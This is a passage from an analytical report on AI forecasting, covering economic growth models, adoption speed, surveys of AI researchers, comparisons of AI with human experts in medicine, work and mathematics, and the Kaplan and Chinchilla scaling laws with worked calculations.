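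The second premise is about price. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to AI only if the AI produces more per dollar than a person does. If an expert charges $100 an hour and completes one analysis an hour, an AI that completes ten an hour is worth using at $500 an hour but not at $1,200. Running costs could rise if demand for chips outgrew supply. Cotra says that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, but expects high demand to create strong pressure to build and automate more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that their number is limited by scarce expertise, which is again a problem of tacit knowledge.

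### When the slowest task sets the pace

The third premise is the one that economists' models challenge most directly. If a project needs many different tasks, being brilliant at some of them doesn't make up for being slow at the rest. Jones models a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people. Suppose AI makes the machines infinitely productive and also takes over some of the people's tasks. The laboratory's rate of progress then rises by a factor of

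1 / (2/3 × ρ)^k

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still have to do, and k depends on how easily extra effort on one task can make up for weakness in another. If it can't do so at all, k is 1. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields whose estimate for the median field corresponds to a k of about 2.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Progress if k = 2 | Progress if k = 1 |
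|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 75% | 36 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

Even infinitely good AI therefore can't reach Jones's tenfold threshold until it takes over about 53 percent of human research tasks if k is 2, or 85 percent if k is 1. These figures are generous to AI because they assume that telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings become infinitely productive along with the computers. If AI can do only half of what the non-labour budget pays for, the 2.25 in the first row falls to 1.44.

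Jones supports the model with an example from his own field. Economists can now do some calculations in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, but their understanding of the economy has not advanced thousands of times faster. The estimate of k is less certain, because the study compared teams of human researchers with each other, not with machines.

The table also contains the best reply to the objection. If k is 2, raising AI's share of the tasks from 50 to 90 percent makes progress 25 times faster, because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck. The speedup therefore depends on how much of the research AI can do, which varies by field. Almost all the work in pure mathematics is thinking, whereas particle physicists and drug developers spend much of their time on experiments. Amodei's country of geniuses would be transformative in mathematics by Jones's standard, but not in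 a field where more than half of the human tasks must be done outside a computer.

Jones thinks slow tasks limit economic growth at two levels. They hold back each field of research, and the fields that progress slowly then hold back the whole economy. If software improved a hundredfold while housing and health care stayed the same, people would still spend much of their income on housing and health care. To accelerate growth tenfold, AI would have to speed up most kinds of research, including those that need laboratories.

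### How fast institutions adopt AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. A hospital could buy an excellent system for reading scans this year, but retraining staff and settling who is liable for mistakes might take much longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though its drawbacks are obvious.

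Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They add that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was remarkable because it lasted so long.

This is also why they deny that AGI is a milestone. The atomic bomb was one because nobody could miss the explosion and it had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has no obvious threshold to observe and no immediate effect on the economy, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not help businesses or governments decide what to do. They make a partial exception for self-improving AI. They doubt it would remove the limits on adoption, but accept that it could cause sudden jumps in AI methods and want early warning of it.

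Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly, so rapid progress doesn't refute this view. AI's successes in mathematics support the first premise, but evidence about the fourth has to come from how people use AI, and counting users isn't enough. In early figures that Narayanan cites, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

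Cotra replies that the AI industry, unlike a hospital, is lightly regulated, quick to adopt new technology, and already trying to automate its own research. Cotra doubts that any obstacles would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could do the supplier's work itself.

Cotra's estimate of a couple of years and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades could both be right, because they refer to different parts of the economy. AI companies might automate almost all of their own work while hospitals and courts change slowly. By Jones's reasoning, overall growth would then depend heavily on the hospitals and courts, but an AI system could be dangerous before they changed.

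The speed of adoption is also partly a choice. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions matter, but they don't treat existing ones as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology", apparently using "transformative" in its weaker sense, since they have long compared AI to electricity.

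### AI that could do without people

Cotra proposes a milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, that doesn't depend on comparison with humans or on growth statistics. It is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The whole industrial base, from mining quartz and making chips to repairing the power grid, would have to be able to run without humans, whereas adequacy requires only that AI research could continue without human researchers.

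The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them and no robots were available to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage, since anyone who thinks companies would leave such AI unused disagrees about the future and not just about what a word means.

In early 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

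Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee once wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to become widespread. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but six years later they were still uncommon. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They lack anything like the human hand, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is too expensive to use, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra thinks the robots' main problem is their "brains", which are improving quickly, and points out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year.

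The time needed to build enough robots depends heavily on how many are required. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in the first year, doubled production every year and none of the robots wore out, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra says millions of bodies would be needed, while Lee says 100 million to a billion. This rate of growth is compatible with Cotra's figure and ten-year timeline, but production would have to grow faster to reach Lee's figure in the same time.

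They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated AI population would still need. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people, and thinks the number could fall to thousands well before it reaches zero. Lee finds thousands implausible because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, such as working at a particular mine in Chile or crawling under a building to connect a cable. Both would change their forecasts based on trends in the number and quality of humanoid robots, and Lee would look especially at the robots' cost and ease of repair.

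AI could become transformative long before it became self-sufficient. Even if people still did all the mining and repairs, AI might do enough research to multiply the growth rate.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption can explain the gap between the two dates only if many respondents ignored them.

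Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause. The gap exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys as well, so it isn't an accident of one sample. There were several differences between the questions:

- **Preparation:** Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go.
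- **Assumptions:** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- **Respondents:** 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation.

The preparation plausibly causes at least part of the gap. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably have it in mind when asked about all jobs, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular job to mind.

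The two forecasts are much closer at lower probabilities. Respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037, a gap of 10 years instead of 69. Most of the difference therefore comes from the later part of the forecasts, where people who expect very slow progress strongly affect the combined result.

The form of the question also affected the estimates. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50 percent chance, which implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. A third method, based on how far researchers thought their own areas had already come towards human level, gave a median of 19 years.

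Comparisons with older surveys can mislead too, because the meaning of HLMI has changed. Karnofsky cites a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which it meant AI that could do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. Grace and colleagues define it as AI that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers directly estimated how soon effects would follow ability. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress worldwide would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, this was still the most recent large survey in early 2026, but its age makes its forecast dates a poor guide to what AI researchers think now.

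## Whether AI can be measured against the best humans

Definitions like HLMI, powerful AI and TED-AI assume that somebody could tell when a machine had overtaken people. Testing the claim that a system is better than top experts takes a good deal of work. A tester has to decide who the experts are, arrange a fair contest, look at the system's worst answers as well as its best, and find judges who can recognise work better than their own.

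### Whether a human standard exists

Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI, because no fixed human standard exists. People differ, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to use, how to combine a person's abilities into one level, or how much time and equipment to allow. Majumdar adds that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They do well at tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, such as understanding a hint in conversation, and badly at others, such as multiplying very large numbers.

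Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Suppose that task t comes up with probability μ(t), and that a system working within the budget scores Π(t) on it, between 0 and 1. Its average performance is then

G = Σ μ(t) × Π(t)

How an AI system compares with the best humans overall depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. A system that scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.3 at video editing gets 0.78 overall if 80 percent of the tasks are mathematics and 20 percent are video editing, and 0.42 if the proportions are reversed.

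A small change in the mix of tasks can affect whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system qualifies if it fails at no more than 5 percent of tasks, and it currently fails at 3 percent. If someone replaces slightly more than 2 percent of the tasks with ones it can't do, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but that is true only of a system that barely passes. A system that failed at almost none of the original tasks would still qualify after someone replaced nearly 5 percent of them.

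These arguments count against the claim that an AI is simply "better than humans", but they don't rule out practical comparisons. In Majumdar's own framework, a claim is well defined once it states the tasks, the measure and the resources. To compare an AI with people, a tester only has to name the people as well. For example, "This program beats each of the twenty highest-rated chess players over 100 games" is either true or false, however much people differ. Such a comparison also doesn't depend on whether people are general problem-solvers, just as a crane can lift more than any human even though humans are not especially good at lifting.

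But each such comparison covers only a narrow range of tasks. To show that an AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, testers would need thousands of comparisons and an agreed way to weight them. They would also need to know who the top experts are. Few professions have ratings like those in chess, so testers usually recruit whichever professionals are available.

### Microsoft's medical study

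In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing patients. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), reports that the system was 83 percent accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

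MAI-DxO has to gather a patient's information step by step, as a doctor would, whereas most earlier medical AI received it all at once. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its ideas after each result. It uses what Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 version in which a single language model played all five members of the panel. For example, one member kept a ranked list of the most likely diseases, while another looked for evidence against the leading one.

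The physicians were not the best available for these cases. In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that they were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The article also reports that physicians scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. These resources therefore helped considerably, but they closed less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between the unaided physicians and the AI.

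The 2025 version of the study compared AI and physicians on less equal terms. The 21 physicians, 17 of them in primary care, could not use search engines or language models. They averaged 20 percent accuracy, while the AI's most accurate configuration reached 85.5 percent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test had taken away the textbooks, colleagues and other resources that doctors rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban searching, because the cases are online and a physician could have looked up the answer. They also acknowledged that generalists would normally refer some of these patients to specialists, and asked whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with hospital teams.

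Scores varied widely even among 21 generalist physicians. The most accurate scored 41 percent, about twice the average. This was still far below the AI's score, but nobody knows how much better the best specialist in each field would have done.

The patients were simulated. In the 2025 version, a language model read the full case file and revealed a finding only when a physician or the AI asked for it. If either ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the model invented a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies thought eight might be problematic, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

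Another language model graded the answers against the published diagnoses. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model on five. They thought it had graded four of those too strictly, so the grading was probably not a serious weakness.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. None of the patients in the journal's cases were healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. A doctor who always suspected something rare might do well on these cases and badly in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to everyday medicine, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

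This kind of test also cannot show that an AI is better at diagnosis than the best medical teams, because somebody had to establish the correct diagnosis before the journal could publish each case. At most, an AI could reach the same answers faster or at lower cost. The study is strong evidence that AI outperforms generalists who work alone on hard cases, which is a much weaker claim than the "superintelligence" in Microsoft's title.

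### Parity on tasks without parity in jobs

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI with people who work in the relevant industry, which makes it a better test of expertise. It contains realistic tasks from many occupations in the American economy, and hundreds of experts helped build it. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the benchmark by February 2026. But the effects on the economy were still small.

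One explanation is that a benchmark has to be quick to run and grade, so its designers choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Much of a real job is working out what the task is, finding the necessary information and noticing when something has gone wrong.

The essay tests this by giving AI agents three tasks from the job of writing for Epoch AI. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong. The second was to write an article from data the author supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the author still found it easier to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from one website to others, which takes a person about two hours. One agent managed to transfer the main text but made up the footnotes.

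Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the results are out of date. They still show how poorly a person can guess what an AI will find difficult, since the dullest of the three tasks, copying the article, went worst. Even if AI learned to do all three, the author did not expect to lose the job immediately. For example, if AI became better at preparing podcast questions, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

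By August 2026 there were some signs that AI was affecting employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Other studies from the same year reach different conclusions about whether AI causes such gaps. Either way, a gap among the youngest workers is a much smaller effect than one would expect if AI that matches experts on GDPval could replace them.

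### A model's best and worst answers

An average score can also hide how unreliable a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question.

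Two models that each score 97 percent on a single try can score very differently when a question counts only if they answer it correctly on every try. The first model always fails the same 3 percent of questions, so it still scores 97 percent however often the exam is repeated. The second has an independent 3 percent chance of failing any question on any try, so after five tries it has answered only 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, of the questions correctly every time. The first model is easier to work with because its users can learn what to avoid. The actual drop in exam scores suggests that the best models are at least partly like the second.

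About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst matters in comparisons with experts because people expect a good pharmacist to know more than other pharmacists and to read the label correctly every time.

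People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. How much consistency matters depends on the work. A system that produces a hundred designs for a bridge needs to get only one right if engineers can tell which are safe, but for a system that flies an aeroplane, one bad landing in a hundred is a disaster. A model's best work is therefore most valuable in fields like mathematics, where somebody can check it before using it.

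### Mathematics as the clearest case

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. The first dates from 1946, when the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

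The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. One such map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and its inverse, also a polynomial map, subtracts x² from the second number. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which describes how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions, is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

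A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Three famous results could be lucky successes among thousands of failures, so a count from a fixed list is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is sixteen times the previous record pace of four in a year.

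Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced over the past decade. These shares don't support the possible objection that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which might require less insight than a proof. The ranking measures fame more than difficulty, but famous problems are the ones that the most mathematicians have tried to solve.

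An old open problem is a much better test than Microsoft's medical cases. The best people in the field have had decades to work on it, with any tools they liked and the freedom to consult anyone. There is also no answer to look up or to learn from training data. An AI that solves such a problem has done something the whole profession had tried and failed to do.

But proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. People chose these problems and had established their importance long before AI attempted them. Solving them is weak evidence that AI can decide which new questions are worth asking, or invent a theory that other mathematicians will use for a century. A successful proof also shows only that the system can perform at a very high level, not how often it fails or how poor its worst work is.

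### Why people can check a proof but not a strategy

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a long time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021,027, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 1,009 × 2,003 is correct. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof even if they could not have found it themselves, because each step has to follow from earlier steps or accepted facts by fixed rules.

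The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case of a result that is easier to check than to find. A mathematician can verify it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

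Long proofs take more work to check, and human reviewers sometimes miss errors. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by writing the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. They still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant to prove, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Nobody can check a business strategy this way. Suppose an AI advises a carmaker to close half of its factories, and the company's profits double within five years. The advice may have caused the increase, or the price of steel may have fallen. To find out, someone would have to know how the company would have done if it had kept the factories open. An experienced executive could examine the AI's reasoning, but if the AI is better than any executive, its best advice might look like a mistake to them.

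Chess players also make strategic decisions that observers don't understand. But they play thousands of games under the same rules, so a weak player can tell from the results which of two programs is stronger. Companies rarely get to repeat a decision under the same conditions.

Taste is even harder to measure, because there may be no later result to judge it by. If most critics prefer an AI's novel to the best human novels, this shows only that they like it. If they don't, an admirer can reply that they failed to appreciate it, and nobody can prove otherwise. Research taste is somewhat easier to judge, because good experiments eventually lead to discoveries, but this may take years, and the discoveries also depend on luck and funding.

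| Work | What shows whether it is good | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows by the rules | Minutes to months |
| Chess | Results of many games | Hours or days |
| Medical diagnosis | Further tests, or how the illness develops | Days to years |
| Research taste | Later discoveries, which also depend on luck | Years |
| Business strategy | One outcome with many causes | Years |
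| Novel | Readers' opinions | No definite end |

The claim that an AI is better than top experts is therefore easiest to establish for the first few rows of the table. If an AI were equally far ahead of people in business strategy, confirming this would take much longer. Judges could also overrate an AI's strategies because it sounded confident and wrote well.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, and that an AI therefore can't reliably certify itself. The argument resembles Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about properties of what programs do. That theorem also applies to sorting a list correctly, yet programmers still prove that particular sorting programs work. It rules out any single method that works for every system, but a tester assessing one system doesn't need such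 a method.

### Whether AGI already exists

These difficulties help explain why people who know the same test results disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, Cotra and many others who worry about catastrophic risks from AI objected. The two sides may agree on some parts of that definition.

Cotra and Ball could agree about much of "outperform humans". Cotra accepted that AI agents already surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks, which they complete in one go. But she objected that the agents did worse on long, open-ended projects because they lacked human abilities such as flexible long-term memory and learning on the job. She did not think better instructions or software around the model would be enough to fix this. Her dispute with Ball is therefore mainly about "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work".

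Cotra gives managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something Opus 4.5 couldn't do. This is a weak argument against Ball if he relies on OpenAI's definition, because an AI could fail at running vending machines and still outperform people at most paid work. It is stronger if he relies on the Wikipedia definition Cotra also quotes, which requires AI to match or surpass people at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The point about learning on the job is a better objection under both definitions, since nearly every job requires it.

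A defender of Ball's view could reply that AI doesn't have to work the way an employee does. If it can do most of the tasks that people are paid for, and a manager gives it the right information each time, it may not need to remember last week's work. This reasonably describes a very useful tool, but it's difficult to call a system "highly autonomous" if a manager has to supply it with information all day.

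The models of late 2026 are far stronger than Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that Astra could qualify as AGI. The mathematical results are very strong evidence that AI can outperform the best humans at some intellectual work, but they are less relevant to the parts of the definition that Cotra disputed. OpenAI's agents still often need help with research tasks that take a few hours, and a large share of paid work is physical. The claim that AGI already exists is therefore hard to defend under OpenAI's own wording, though it is easy to defend if "AGI" is read generously.

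Cotra does not think the argument over the word matters much. She agrees that existing systems are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and says she won't fight much with anyone who finds the term too vague, which is partly why she tries to avoid it. Her vending machine test is at least easy to run. An AI and a group of human shopkeepers could each manage a machine for a year with the same starting money, and the accounts would show who had done better.

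## The scaling argument and what scaling laws show

Many people who expect AI to match top experts expect it because of scale. Language models have become more capable as companies trained them with more compute and data, and proponents of the scaling argument think that more of the same will take them to expert level. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as compute and data grow.
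2. Lower prediction error brings broader ability.
3. Compute and data, or better algorithms that have the same effect, will keep growing.
4. Current methods lack nothing essential for expert-level work.

If all four claims are true and the growth lasts long enough, expert-level systems will follow. Growth depends on chips, money and text. The claim that nothing essential is missing depends on what current training methods can teach. The claims about error and ability are easier to test, because researchers have measured both in thousands of models.

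### The laws of 2020 and 2022

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50 percent and 4.6 if p was 1 percent. Researchers usually report the average loss on text the model did not see in training.

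Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this average changes with scale. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei was one of them. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, if they divided the compute well between model size and length of training,

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range of compute, and the shape of the network made little difference.

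Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years, companies mostly made their models larger and trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

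Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model that was four times as large but had trained on far less text, and it beat Gopher on most tests. They also fitted a formula to their results:

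L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the average loss at the end of training.
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody could always know the next word of a text.
- **A** and **a** determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows.
- **B** and **b** do the same for the limited amount of data.

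The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the last two terms are

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 0.2467

This sum is the reducible error, the part of the loss that more scale can remove. Suppose a company has 100 times the compute and uses it to make the model and the data each ten times as large. The terms become 0.0382 and 0.0856, which add up to 0.1238, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible error. If the company had instead made the model 100 times as large and trained it on the same text, the reducible error would have fallen only to 0.181, because the data term would not have changed.

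### Correcting the constants

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, but they had probably done fewer than 500. One of them later explained that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

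| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible error at Chinchilla's scale | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible error with 100 times the compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.94 and 1.81 | 1.97 and 1.89 |
| Typical probability given to the correct token, before and after | 14.4% and 16.3% | 13.9% and 15.2% |

(The typical probability is the geometric mean, e^−L.) The correction doesn't change the main lesson, since the reducible error still falls by slightly more than half. It also makes the formula consistent with Chinchilla itself, which used 20 training tokens per parameter. The original formula implied that developers should use about 70, while the corrected one gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice to grow model size and data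 together holds up well.

### How far to trust the laws

Nobody has derived these laws from a well-established theory. Kaplan and colleagues called the relation between loss and model size "especially mysterious" and warned that, without a theory, it was difficult to know when to trust it. Their formula cannot hold at every scale, because it predicts that loss will keep falling toward zero, while the unpredictability of language sets a minimum above zero. So a curve can fit a millionfold range of compute and still have the wrong shape beyond it. Hoffmann and colleagues added a term for this minimum loss, but noticed a slight bend in their results that their formula did not capture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

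The laws also assume that developers do everything else well. Before training, for example, they must choose settings such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for a scaling law in tiny models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they found no law, and they needed 256 combinations to find an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. This helps explain why earlier researchers found small-scale laws unreliable, and it suggests that poor tuning causes some apparent failures of scaling. Even so, Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

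The first premise is therefore well supported for pretraining, at least for a further increase in training compute of roughly a hundredfold with similar data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes slightly less than three years.

### No human level in the formula

No value of L, the model's loss, corresponds to the ability of a competent nurse or a Nobel laureate. E is not a human level either, because it is the loss of a perfect predictor, and no person predicts perfectly. Knowing exactly what a model's loss will be in 2030 would therefore not be enough to know what the model could do.

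There is good reason to expect some connection between predicting text well and being capable across many subjects. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that people can pose almost any intellectual challenge as text, so a model that predicts text well must handle a huge range of subjects. For example, the only reliable way to predict the number that follows "the answer is" in a new physics exercise is to solve the exercise.

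But the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them require anything so difficult. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a hard step of reasoning, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 2. The probability it gives to the correct token rises from 2 percent to 14 percent, but its average loss falls by only 0.002, while the hundredfold increase in compute above lowered the average by 0.12. A model could become much better at reasoning with almost no change in its loss, or reduce its loss considerably by learning more names and turns of phrase, without reasoning any better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by training a second neural network to predict how well the model will do on each task from its losses on individual tokens and earlier test scores.

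Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts, including the mathematical part, and its average score on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects was more than 7 percentage points higher. Yet it scored 32 percent on the college mathematics questions, while Gopher scored 37. A difference of a few questions may be chance, but better prediction clearly did not improve the score in every subject.

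The training text also affects what a lower loss means. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared models that differed in size, design and training data. They found that the data largely determined how loss on one set of texts carried over to other texts and tasks, while size and design mattered much less. *Small-Scale Experiments* draws on this work to argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities. This supports a modest version of the second premise. Lower loss on a given body of text reflects real progress, but researchers can find out which abilities it brings only by testing the models.

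### Predicting scores on tasks

Some researchers have tried to extend scaling laws from loss to test scores, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 percent) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in method could also alter the result. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell as loss decreased in one study, but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways.

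Models may also improve at the other 61 percent of tasks, since some of the apparent lack of trend comes from comparing models that are too similar. On BoolQ, a reading test, one set of models showed no trend, while another set with a wider range of losses showed one more clearly.

A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion by leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that, on twelve common benchmarks,

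−log Q = K / C^c

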